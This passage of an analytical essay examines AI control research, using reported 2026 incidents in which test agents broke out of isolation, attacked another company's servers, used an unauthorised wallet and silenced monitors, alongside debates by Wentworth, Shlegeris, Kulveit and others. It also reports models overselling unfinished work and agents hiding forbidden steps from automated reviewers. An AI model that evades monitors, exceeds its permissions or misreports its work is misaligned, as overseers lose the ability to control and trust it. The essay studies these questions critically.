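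The claim that known methods would have worked fits OpenAI's estimate about its monitors, though it also rests on hindsight. The comparison between control and alignment is harder to support, because one incident can show that a company neglected control but not that the next million dollars would do more there than in alignment. The hundredfold improvement with ChatGPT's software and instructions is hard to attribute to either control or alignment, because instructions change what a model tries to do without retraining or confining it.

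Kapoor and Narayanan add that the harmful behaviour became public while agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. They say this supports their view that such dangers grow gradually and give people time to respond. Alignment researchers can accept the observation and still worry, since it suggests that OpenAI could reconstruct the attack partly because its agents hid so little.

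The Indian Express argues that weak containment is a reason to improve security and that badly specified objectives are a reason to improve alignment. The case for slowing AI development would become much stronger if capable systems began to defeat serious attempts to control them. The incidents provide little evidence of that, because the attempts to control the agents were so incomplete.

### The trouble with "rogue"

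Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject the popular description of these events as AIs going rogue. They find the fear of a rogue AI contradictory because the imagined system has general intelligence yet can't see when carrying out a command literally has become absurd. They argue that a person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether it makes sense, while a language model can't do this and only extends a "plot" that someone else has begun. On their account, an agent that breaks into another company to pass a test has reached the limits of its generality rather than rebelled.

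Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't fit this argument well. A few agents looked at the message board, judged the activity wrong and declined to join. Archer and Suhendra could answer that these agents were also continuing a familiar story about a person who refuses. But then the theory allows for both agents that attack and agents that refuse, and it doesn't help a developer predict which the next test will produce. Hugging Face would also have had the same damage to repair whether or not its attackers could reflect on their plans.

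Others object that the word "rogue" excuses the companies. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026), a law scholar says it suggests that developers could have done little to prevent the attack. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, calls this kind of language "responsibility laundering" in an interview with The Indian Express. She says companies describe an AI system as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, and as a mere tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane. The timeline supports the objection, since people at OpenAI decided to let the test continue in June and to restart it in July. But the agents' behaviour can still matter, because a company can be negligent with a system that is also becoming harder to manage.

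### Containing what nobody can see

After the summer's incidents, developers quickly moved to isolate their agents more strictly. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because nobody can contain or control what they can't detect, and the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

The delays at OpenAI support her argument. The company's isolated environment failed in May, but its leaders did not understand how badly until July. The model that used someone else's wallet went undetected for three months. If an isolated environment has no monitor inside it, its operators learn that it has failed when something outside it breaks, as happened with another company's servers in July.

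Detection may have improved since then. In September OpenAI noticed within days that an agent in training had got round a restriction on internet access. But the published delays don't show whether detection is improving overall, because they include only the incidents that someone eventually found. A company that never found its worst incidents would appear to have a better record than one that found them late. The October reports of agents silencing monitors add to the concern that some incidents are missed.

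### What oversight stopped

In the second half of the year, companies did stop valuable work. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model that had led the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this training on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI says its precautions caused significant costs and delays.

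Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that after the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and announced a wider pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools.

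These pauses were more than a show of restraint, but they came after the incidents, and each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart. If OpenAI had restarted too early, no outsider would have had the authority to object.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for oversight. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Unlike Alyeska's oil spill plan, these tests exposed a fault before customers had the model and led the company to stop a profitable launch.

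It is still only one decision, made by a company that regulators and journalists were watching closely. Outsiders don't know how badly the model did or what score would have been good enough. Shelving a public release also doesn't protect anyone from a model the company keeps using internally, and OpenAI had never released the model that did most to drive the attack on Hugging Face.

### Absent, weak or illusory?

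The 2026 incidents included failures of monitoring, isolation and response to alarms. No one monitored the July tests, and the isolation Anthropic thought it had was missing. OpenAI had tested its isolation, but it was weak, and agents got through it more than once. People also received a correct warning and did not act on it.

The confidence in these safeguards was misplaced. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July because its staff thought they had fixed the problem, and on 21 July the company still called the environment highly isolated. But the case differs from Clarke's fantasy documents because Alyeska had no equipment that could have recovered most of the oil, whereas OpenAI already owned a monitor that would probably have detected what its agents were doing. OpenAI could also have stopped the test at any time.

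The incidents are a good reason not to take a company's word that it has control of its AI systems, though they are weak evidence that present systems can't be controlled. We can learn much less from them about models that are better at hiding what they do, because the agents involved in July wrote down their intentions where investigators could later read them.

Independent assessments may provide better evidence. In November OpenAI agreed to give four independent organisations access to its internal models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. One of them, METR, will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR publishes the share of misbehaviour that the monitors miss, outsiders will no longer have to rely on OpenAI's estimate of what those monitors would have caught in July.

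## Does control research address the wrong danger?

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who expects superintelligence, argues that control could work on every AI system of the next few years and still leave most of the danger in place. He thinks the disaster that control guards against is only a small part of the risk.

### Wentworth's two stages

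According to Wentworth, control research deals only with scheming, and only in early transformative AI. This is the first AI that can greatly speed up research, and it is roughly human-level. Control researchers themselves often say they don't expect their methods to carry over to superintelligence.

Superintelligence comes later in his simplified model and is far more dangerous. He expects it to kill people or permanently take away their power unless someone solves hard technical problems before building it, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to solve them. Control researchers hope early AI can help solve these problems, provided it doesn't escape or sabotage the research.

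Wentworth replies that early AI is therefore most likely to fail people by not solving the problem. Many researchers he knows put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 to 20 per cent, because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for early scheming, but thinks these researchers leave out most of the danger, which comes from the stronger systems that follow.

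The argument also applies if there are more than two stages. If several generations of AI come before superintelligence, each has to help make the next one safe and able to do the same for its successor. Preventing the earliest generation from attacking anyone would not be enough to ensure this.

### How slop leads to disaster

In what Wentworth considers the most typical path to disaster, a company builds an early AI that greatly speeds up research. Its alignment team asks the AI how to make superintelligence safe, and the AI answers with "slop", work that looks fine but is careless or wrong. The team has only worked on present-day models and doesn't see the flaw. It can't test the answer by building a superintelligence without risking everyone's life. The company decides the problem is solved, lets its AI improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late, if at all.

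A reader asked whether the company would be able to tell good work from slop by then, since the same AI would be solving old puzzles in physics and biology. Wentworth answered that an AI could produce real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop in alignment. People can check a prediction in physics, so training can reward correct answers. Where evaluators can't easily tell good work from bad, training rewards whatever appeals to them.

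He describes several variations. The AI might flatter the team by finding clever arguments for ideas the team already favours. The team might ask the AI to criticise its own proposal and get a defence with a fatal gap, because an argument that convinces the team is easier to find than a real solution. Or someone might examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, which would reassure everyone even though an honest AI can still be wrong.

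### Would the company have stopped if it had known?

Wentworth's story is a comfort argument of the causal kind, because the false belief removes a reason to stop. The belief could arise without anyone lying. Like the oil-spill planners Clarke studied, the company might carry over its confidence from a smaller problem and expect the methods that had kept early AI under control to work on superintelligence.

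But confidence causes the disaster only if the company would otherwise have waited. It wouldn't have in those of Wentworth's variations where the company never asks its alignment team for a solution, or where its leaders want the team only for safetywashing. A commenter made this point in reply to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a 2025 post in which the alignment researcher Abram Demski found the slop path plausible and asked what would make it less likely. The commenter said that people can convince themselves without an AI's help, and gave the example of Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of fears about AI, who in the commenter's view already wrongly believes that he has solved the alignment problem. If companies will build superintelligence anyway, it makes little difference whether early AI gives them slop or admits that it doesn't know.

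Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause gives this objection some weight. Better knowledge would help most when a company, or a government with power over it, is willing to act on bad news.

### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the main proponents of AI control, replied in the comments on Wentworth's essay. He called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations, and wrote that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". But he found the essay very unconvincing as an argument for giving control less than about 20 per cent of all research effort on AI safety.

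Shlegeris thinks that stopping early AI from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a large scale, would be good in almost any future. He considers this common sense and thinks sceptics should have to show why it is safe to ignore the problem. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, although most work at the time dealt with preventing sudden catastrophes. This would help when an AI was deliberately spoiling alignment research, but not when it produced poor work ("slop") without meaning to, which Shlegeris wants people to study as a separate problem.

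He admitted that he had never justified the importance of control with a detailed estimate. The 20 per cent is a judgement about how to divide the field's effort, and Wentworth proposed no figure of his own. The two could therefore agree about every limitation of control and still disagree about how much of that effort it should get.

Another commenter asked why Wentworth singled out control, since no technical research can prevent reckless leadership and researchers who fool themselves can ruin any project. Wentworth replied that technical understanding does help. In a well-understood field like electrical engineering, he argued, managers can use the knowledge, officials can base rules on it, and ordinary researchers are less likely to deceive themselves. He accepted that other kinds of AI safety research share control's weakness to some extent, so his argument also counts against much of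 the field.

About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found where they disagreed. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth said neither had argued seriously against the other on this, and that not every debate is worth having.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant to their disagreement but doesn't settle it. One reason Wentworth gave for his view was that simply reading an AI's written reasoning might keep working well enough. OpenAI's agents did write down what they were doing, but the company's monitors weren't running, so this simple safeguard gave no protection.

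### Putting numbers on the two stages

One commenter on Wentworth's essay applied the model to an example in which the risk of disaster is 10 per cent in the first stage and 99 per cent in the second. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent. If a billion dollars spent on control cuts the first risk to 5 per cent, the chance of survival rises to 0.95 per cent. If the same money spent on alignment cuts the second risk to 98 per cent, the chance rises to 1.8 per cent. In this example, spending on alignment therefore increases the chance of survival by 18 times as much as spending on control.

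The commenter nevertheless thought the model supported spending billions on both. In a world of eight billion people, even a gain of 0.05 percentage points equals four million lives on average.

These figures assume that a billion dollars spent on a stage roughly halves the odds of disaster in that stage. Halving odds of 99 to 1 lowers the risk by only one point, to about 98 per cent. At a lower starting risk, halving the odds is very different from cutting one point, as the table shows. The first-stage risk is 10 per cent in every row unless control reduces it.

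| Second-stage risk | Survival with no extra money | Control halves the first risk | Alignment cuts the second risk by one point | Alignment halves the odds of a second-stage disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 45.9% | 60% |
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 72.9% | 80% |

If the second-stage risk is 20 per cent, control adds four points, while alignment spending adds 0.9 if it still cuts that risk by only one point. On that assumption, control is the better use of the money whenever the second-stage risk is below 82 per cent. But if alignment spending halves the second-stage risk, it adds more than control unless that risk is lower than the first-stage risk.

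Someone who prioritizes control may be less pessimistic about superintelligence than Wentworth, or may doubt that funding can produce much progress on alignment. Another commenter took the second position, arguing that a great advance in alignment would be worth more than one in control but seemed harder to achieve.

The calculation also treats the stages as independent, although both sides think they are connected. If success with early AI made a company careless enough to raise the second risk from 99 to about 99.05 per cent, that would cancel the whole benefit of control. Jan Kulveit, another critic, thinks control might also prevent small accidents that would have alarmed people. But if control stopped an AI from sabotaging alignment research and so cut the second risk to 98 per cent, survival would rise to 1.9 per cent, more than alignment spending alone achieved. When the second risk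 is this high, small indirect effects on it matter more than the direct benefit of a safer first stage.

### How the argument moved in 2026

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped start the control programme, came closer to Wentworth's view in April 2026. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he described using two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on long and difficult tasks. They often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. Asking another copy of the model to review the work helped, but the reviewers sometimes accepted misleading write-ups even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for.

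Greenblatt now thinks the most likely future is one he calls "Slopolis", in which highly capable AIs do poor work that looks good wherever people find results hard to check. At the start of 2025 he had expected more blatant cheating instead. He calls his concern "pretty similar" to Wentworth's, but is more hopeful that some employees will notice the problem and that remedies will help. He gave a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks. He thought something like it would very likely persist on work where even experts often disagree.

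This is one researcher's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, and he acknowledges that his way of using them brings out such faults. Greenblatt thinks scheming is less likely for now, partly because models still reason in readable text, but he still expects to worry about it much more as they improve. He also suspects that slop and scheming can have the same cause. If training rewards a model for looking successful, and the company keeps only models that behave well in use, it may select one that has learned to hide its aims. The two dangers would then be less distinct than Wentworth suggests.

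A month later, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a similar worry in more detail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to judge whether the next is safe. Even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming, people could end up with a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

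Nobody can measure alignment directly, because that would mean putting a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and seeing whether it did. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results mean. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that people rarely make and so don't look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested that the test is about scheming. Training on human approval also removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

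Correct studies can also mislead if someone combines them wrongly. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. If they share one faulty assumption and always fail together, all three will miss it once in ten. Bowkis and colleagues think research done by AI agents is especially prone to shared failures, because the agents have the same training and may be copies of one model.

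Their argument supports Wentworth's point about slop but leaves a role for control. The disaster they describe happens because a flawed assessment lets a scheming successor through. Safeguards against scheming might still limit the damage if that successor is weak enough to contain.

There is also some evidence that AI can do good alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy. For every fault, the leading method also improved results on a test withheld from the agents, and the methods chosen for further trials remained beneficial on larger models. The agents' best methods also beat experienced human researchers' best ideas on all seven faults for which the researchers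 had proposed any. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

Chen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or have links to it, chose these faults because existing tests can measure them. Wentworth predicts slop where checking is hard, so he would expect their success here. When agents worked towards a single test instead of several, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests, which is a small, harmless example of a solution that looks better than it is.

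The study also shows that oversight can help against slop, because the kind of monitoring that looks for scheming can catch some bad research too. Monitoring of 1,601 runs found cheating in 2.4 per cent, which the researchers excluded. Some agents had hidden a forbidden step so that an automated reviewer would approve their method. Nobody knows how many cheats went unnoticed. Whenever people learn to measure another alignment fault, they also have to guess about less of the problem. But there is still no such test for whether a plan would hold for a superintelligence, which is the question that matters most to Wentworth.

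### Nielsen's objection

Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree about how to keep AI from acting against people. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger is instead the power that superintelligence would give to whoever wields it, whether that is a person or an out-of-control machine.

Nielsen builds on Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, the idea that some cheap and easily made technology could destroy civilisation. His main example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence to design a pandemic virus. An aligned system would refuse if its developers wanted it to. But armies, open-source groups and people who object to limits on knowledge will want systems with fewer restrictions, and one such system might be enough for the cult. Deep scientific understanding is hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts.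 Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both modern medicine and nuclear weapons.

Nielsen adds that work on alignment and control makes AI easier to sell, and so brings dangerous capabilities closer. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its permissions, so better control would probably have put it on the market. A commenter raised a similar objection with Shlegeris, expecting tools for getting useful research out of AI to speed up superintelligence at least as much as alignment. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, but added that this doesn't make it wrong. Greenblatt partly agrees with Nielsen. He thinks making AI companies more successful is generally bad, and wants safety researchers to concentrate on AI's problems with tasks that are very hard to check, which companies have less reason to fix themselves.

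Nielsen says people have reason to worry even if they believe that AI will stay under control or that misuse is the only danger, though he asserts neither himself. The reply he takes most seriously is that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, through laws, policing and checks on dangerous materials, and that superintelligence could help with the defence. He doubts that institutions could adapt fast enough. He also admits that he can't prove the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, and that an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks this extremely unlikely.

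If Nielsen is right, the two-stage calculation should include a third risk that neither control nor alignment reduces. A fixed third risk would lower every figure in the table by the same proportion, so the ranking of control and alignment wouldn't change. But if either kind of work brought superintelligence sooner, before institutions were ready, it could raise that risk and cancel some or all of its benefit. Nielsen wants much more work on preventing the spread of dangerous technologies. The market undersupplies this work because companies earn far more from improving AI.

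## Can control that works make people less safe?

In principle, a safeguard that stops small accidents can leave people worse off if it hides a larger danger or encourages them to move towards it. Researchers have studied this effect for decades in flood protection and road safety. They have often found that people take more risks once they feel protected, but they have less often found that the extra risk cancels out the protection.

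### Kulveit's missing warning

Jan Kulveit applied the idea to AI in March 2025 in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, which he describes as mostly a guess about how things will go. If alignment research is going reasonably well, he thinks control makes little difference. If it is failing, he expects control to prevent the medium-sized incidents. Some incidents too minor to change anything would still happen, and a complete AI takeover would become more likely.

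He reasons that any single agent would already find it hard to take over the world, since governments such as China's aren't easy to overthrow. He thinks that in most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, the rest of society would have stopped it anyway, after some damage. That damage would have served as a warning, and people might then have pressed the companies to take alignment more seriously.

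An attempt that a company stops internally would not have the same effect. The full story could destroy the company, so Kulveit expects it to announce only something vague like "our safety systems performed as designed". Readers would probably take this as good news, although it would also mean the company had built an AI that tried to do something terrible.

Wentworth thinks control addresses the wrong danger, whereas Kulveit thinks successful control could increase the danger. Kulveit doesn't object to every way of confining AI, and he thinks methods based on formal proofs or theory are more likely to keep working on stronger systems.

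Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more general argument by comparing AI safety to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. The chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls and is hurt more. They argue that safety measures likewise make the first serious failure more harmful if that failure is certain, if a more powerful AI does more damage when it first fails, and if the measures postpone the failure until AI is more powerful. The conclusion no longer follows if researchers can use the extra time to make failure avoidable. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they can, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Kulveit's argument doesn't assume that failure is certain, but it does assume that the lesson of an early incident is worth more than the harm that control prevents.

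### The dam in numbers

In reply to a critic, Kulveit compared control to a dam that can hold back a river's yearly, five-year and ten-year floods, but not a fifty-year flood. Because the river seems safe, people build houses close to it. A fifty-year flood then destroys more than it would have without the dam, and the flood itself may be worse if the dam bursts.

An invented example shows how much building this would take. Suppose a town has a 20 per cent chance each year of a small flood that destroys 10 houses, and a 2 per cent chance of a large one that destroys 100. Each kind of flood destroys two houses a year on average, so the town loses four. A dam that stops only the small floods halves that loss. The average loss ends up higher than before the dam only if people build until more than 200 houses are in the path of the large flood, because 2 per cent of 200 is four.

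A text on traffic safety from Science Serving Society gives a formula for reactions of this kind. The actual change in safety equals the change engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour, multiplied by (1 + *f*), where *f* measures how people respond. If *f* is 0, nobody reacts. If it is −1, their reaction cancels the whole benefit, and below −1 the safeguard does net harm.

| Houses in the path of the large flood (invented figures) | Average yearly loss with the dam | Compared with no dam | *f* |
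|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 houses | 50% lower | 0 |
| 150 | 3 houses | 25% lower | −0.5 |
| 200 | 4 houses | the same | −1 |
| 300 | 6 houses | 50% higher | −2 |

The dam would also cancel its own benefit if it made a large flood twice as likely, even if nobody built new houses. Smaller increases in both the number of houses and the chance of a large flood can together have the same effect. With 150 houses and a 2.7 per cent chance of a large flood, the town would again lose about four houses a year.

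The dam also prevents the small floods that might have led people to leave, which is closer to Kulveit's point about warning shots. Suppose the same share of owners in every part of the flood plain would have left because of those floods. The dam is then the worse choice only if that share is more than half.

Nobody knows the corresponding figures for AI. The new houses might stand for companies that give their agents more access, or for businesses that rely on them more. The comparison is unfair to control in one respect, because control's defenders expect it to stop some catastrophic attempts as well as small ones. If the dam held back even a quarter of the large floods, it would take about 267 houses to cancel its benefit. But if the large flood stands for human extinction, after which nobody could rebuild as a town can, a slight increase in its probability could outweigh the prevention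 of a great many small incidents.

### What happened behind the levees

The geographer Gilbert White challenged the American belief in flood defences in the 1940s. White (1945) wrote in *Human Adjustment to Floods* that "floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man," because people had moved into the paths of rivers. He estimated that floods caused more than $75 million in property losses and killed about 83 people in an average year. He did not reject levees (embankments that keep a river off its flood plain), and he praised New Orleans for carrying on business behind one. But the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds levees, credits him with showing that they can increase flood damage when people build behind them, unaware of the risk.

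Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks* summarises a study White later led at the University of Chicago. In the 21 years after 1936, the country spent $4 billion to reduce flood danger, yet average yearly losses kept rising. Some developers started building before work on the announced defences had begun. Losses were already growing before 1936, so their continued rise doesn't prove that the defences were the cause.

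The Chicago group's other finding complicates Kulveit's argument. Urban businesses seemed "incapable of prolonged pessimism", even in places that had suffered a catastrophe. If a flood doesn't keep people off a flood plain for long, a medium-sized AI incident may not change people's behavior much either.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, estimated that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50 per cent compared with areas without levees. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time.

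The faster the town is growing, the sooner a response of that size would cancel the imaginary dam's benefit. Suppose all the new houses stand on ground that only the large flood reaches. If the town adds three houses a year with the dam instead of two without it, the 100 extra houses needed to cancel the benefit take a century to appear. If it adds fifteen instead of ten, they take 20 years. Companies are adopting AI quickly, so the faster-growing town is probably the better comparison.

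People don't always respond this way. Ding, Lin and colleagues, in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use data. After a levee went up, urban growth on the protected land sped up more than in the surrounding area. In some counties, however, growth slowed, and over time the national effect reversed. The researchers think regulation may explain this. If so, a town that restricts building can keep most of the benefit of its levee.

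A levee can also make some people less safe even if no new houses are built behind it. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study by Nicholas Pinter and colleagues of the Sny Island district on the Mississippi. The district's levees prevent about $51 million of flood damage a year. But up to a third of the homes behind them face a higher risk of damage than they would without the levees, because levee failures are catastrophic. In the researchers' models, the levees also sent up to eight feet of extra water towards the town of Hannibal, Missouri. House prices reflect this trade-off. *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* (Bradt and Aldy, 2023) estimates that levees raise the value of the homes they protect by 3 per cent and lower the value of nearby homes that face more flooding by 1 per cent.

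Pinter supports levees that protect valuable buildings already standing close together, but he objects to putting a levee around empty land and then building a town there. By the same reasoning, control is easier to defend as a restraint on models people already use than as a company's reason for building a more dangerous model.

### Safer cars and faster drivers

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American rules for safer cars led drivers to take more risks. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) reports his conclusion that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car offset the lives saved inside it. That would make *f* about −1. Robertson notes that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths from seat belts and safer designs.

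Most later estimates of the reaction are smaller. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the effect of the engineering seemed to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no reaction. Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?*, however, thought the reaction was large enough to noticeably weaken the rules' effect, though their estimate was imprecise. According to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, most tests have found some reaction, though they relied on aggregate figures instead of following individual drivers.

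Studies of motor racing differ on whether safety measures reduce harm to drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties the same on average. But Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites a study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in which a compulsory head and neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries even though accidents per race increased.

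Studies of cars usually find that *f* lies between 0 and −1, which means safety rules lose part of their benefit but still save lives. AI companies may react more strongly than ordinary motorists. A company trying to release its model before a rival does has a strong reason to turn a margin of safety into speed, as a racing driver does.

### Would anyone outside have noticed?

A commenter on Kulveit's post who works on control called his argument a "live concern" but doubted that control does more harm than good. The commenter argued that people who look for misbehaviour should find more evidence of it than people who don't, and would be surprised if the best way to alarm the world were to stop looking and hope that something got out.

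The commenter also thought that the public would never see most of the dangerous things a scheming AI might do, such as running unmonitored inside the company, sabotaging research or manipulating staff. If the company didn't catch the AI doing these things, nobody would. Only an escape could cause more alarm if people discovered it later, and only if the AI were strong enough to get out and do obvious damage but too weak to have much chance of taking over. The commenter considered this unlikely and expected an AI to avoid killing people until it had a plausible chance of success.

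Kulveit replied that it matters who "catches" the AI. A company's safety team may learn something that the public never hears, and he doubted that any company would shut down over such a finding. In aviation, his example, governments acted only after people had died, even when specialists already knew about the faults. He also expected incidents of every size, because even quite clever AI will make mistakes when it tries to hide. He thought that with control in place, the attempts that succeed will come from more intelligent and stealthier systems.

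Kulveit pointed to Sydney, the erratic character that an early Microsoft chatbot adopted. Sydney unsettled people outside the industry, and some wanted to free it. He guessed that good control would have prevented the episode. The commenter agreed but doubted that Sydney had done much to make society respond. Another participant expected society to ignore strange incidents until AI had taken large numbers of jobs, when it might be too late to influence the outcome.

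The first commenter then asked whether Kulveit would want developers to publish very powerful models for anyone to download, since this would cause plenty of visible harm. The commenter thought it would kill many people and make it harder to slow AI development. Kulveit's argument therefore needs an upper limit, beyond which the harm from an incident outweighs the value of its lesson.

### Letting harm happen for its lesson

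Another commenter called it "naïvely evil" to knowingly let the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit replied with the dam analogy and said he was not advocating creating warning shots. But the commenter's complaint was that he would choose not to prevent them. In his analogy, some houses already stand beside the river, and he would deny their owners the dam because of a mistake he expects other people to make later. *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also rejects hoping for disasters and calls the idea that they would bring easy support for AI safety a fantasy.

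The objection is decisive against a company that leaves a working monitor off so that the public will learn something. It is weaker against a researcher who works on alignment because they expect control to backfire, since everyone has to choose some projects over others. Kulveit's argument is more persuasive as advice about what to research than about which safeguards to use.

There may also be a way to prevent the harm without losing the warning. Kulveit argues that a stopped attempt teaches nothing because the company describes it vaguely. If companies had to publish what the AI tried to do and how close it came to succeeding, people could learn from the attempt without anyone getting hurt. Kulveit would doubt that a description alarms people as much as damage does.

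### The response to the incidents of 2026

These predictions can be roughly compared with events at OpenAI. Its staff saw warnings in May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but the tests continued and the public didn't learn of the warnings. Kulveit expected this to happen with evidence that only a company sees.

A much larger response followed the attack itself, including the pauses in training, calls for slower development, the White House accord and California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The attack was not the only cause, since other incidents came to light in those months. But action followed the visible damage, when a private alarm had not produced it. The control researcher had not expected public accidents until it was too late, but was mainly thinking of accidents that kill people.

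Control would probably have prevented this warning. If OpenAI's monitors had been running and someone had acted on their alerts, Hugging Face might have avoided the damage, but outsiders might never have learned what happened in May and June.

Kulveit's prediction about vague announcements was less accurate. OpenAI later disclosed more incidents, including, in November, the email-copying programs that an agent never ran. These disclosures were less flattering than an announcement that the safety systems had worked. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a valuable model, because of misbehaviour that it had caught itself. These cases support the commenter who expected that looking for misbehaviour would produce useful evidence. But they all came after the attack, when officials and journalists were watching, and a company may need a public incident before it acts on what it finds in private.

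The political response was weaker than Kulveit had hoped a warning shot would produce. The accord and the pauses were voluntary, and the lawsuit concerns one developer and has yet to succeed. Much of the response consisted of promises of better control. Those promises show that people learned something, but better control may still let developers keep building dangerous systems.

OpenAI has since introduced compulsory monitoring, which should stop more attempts before they reach another company. If Kulveit is right, the public will then hear less about them and worry less, even if the models are no better aligned. He will prove too pessimistic if OpenAI keeps describing stopped attempts as frankly as it did in November and governments respond to them without waiting for one to cause harm.

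## Can a less capable overseer control a more capable system?

Nobody has shown how people could control a superintelligence or proved that they can't. Wentworth and Kulveit both accept that control may work for a time on weaker systems. Other critics argue that people could never control a system far more capable than themselves, and that every promise to do so is therefore false comfort. These critics have good reasons not to trust human supervision alone, but their case that control is impossible is weaker.

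### Vinge's prisoner

The engineer Eric Drexler thought people could keep a superhuman AI behind physical barriers or bind it with rules, then examine its results and use them safely. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. Over some years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes of the masters' time.

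Vinge considered this the mild case, because the prisoner only thinks faster than its captors. A dog's mind running at enormous speed would probably never reach a human insight, and he thought a superintelligence might differ from people as deeply as people differ from dogs. He also doubted that rules would help, because rules strict enough to be safe would make an AI less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the dangerous ones.

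The masters in this story have more power than Vinge credits them with. They own the computer, so they could run it slowly or ask only questions whose answers they can check. But these precautions would also put them at a disadvantage against rivals who don't restrict their systems. The thought experiment is therefore more convincing as an argument about competition than as proof that confinement is impossible.

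### What the theorems prove

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy complains in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that researchers are trying to solve the control problem without having shown that it can be solved. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and concludes that it can't.

He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order and stops at a gym because it has decided that the passenger needs exercise.

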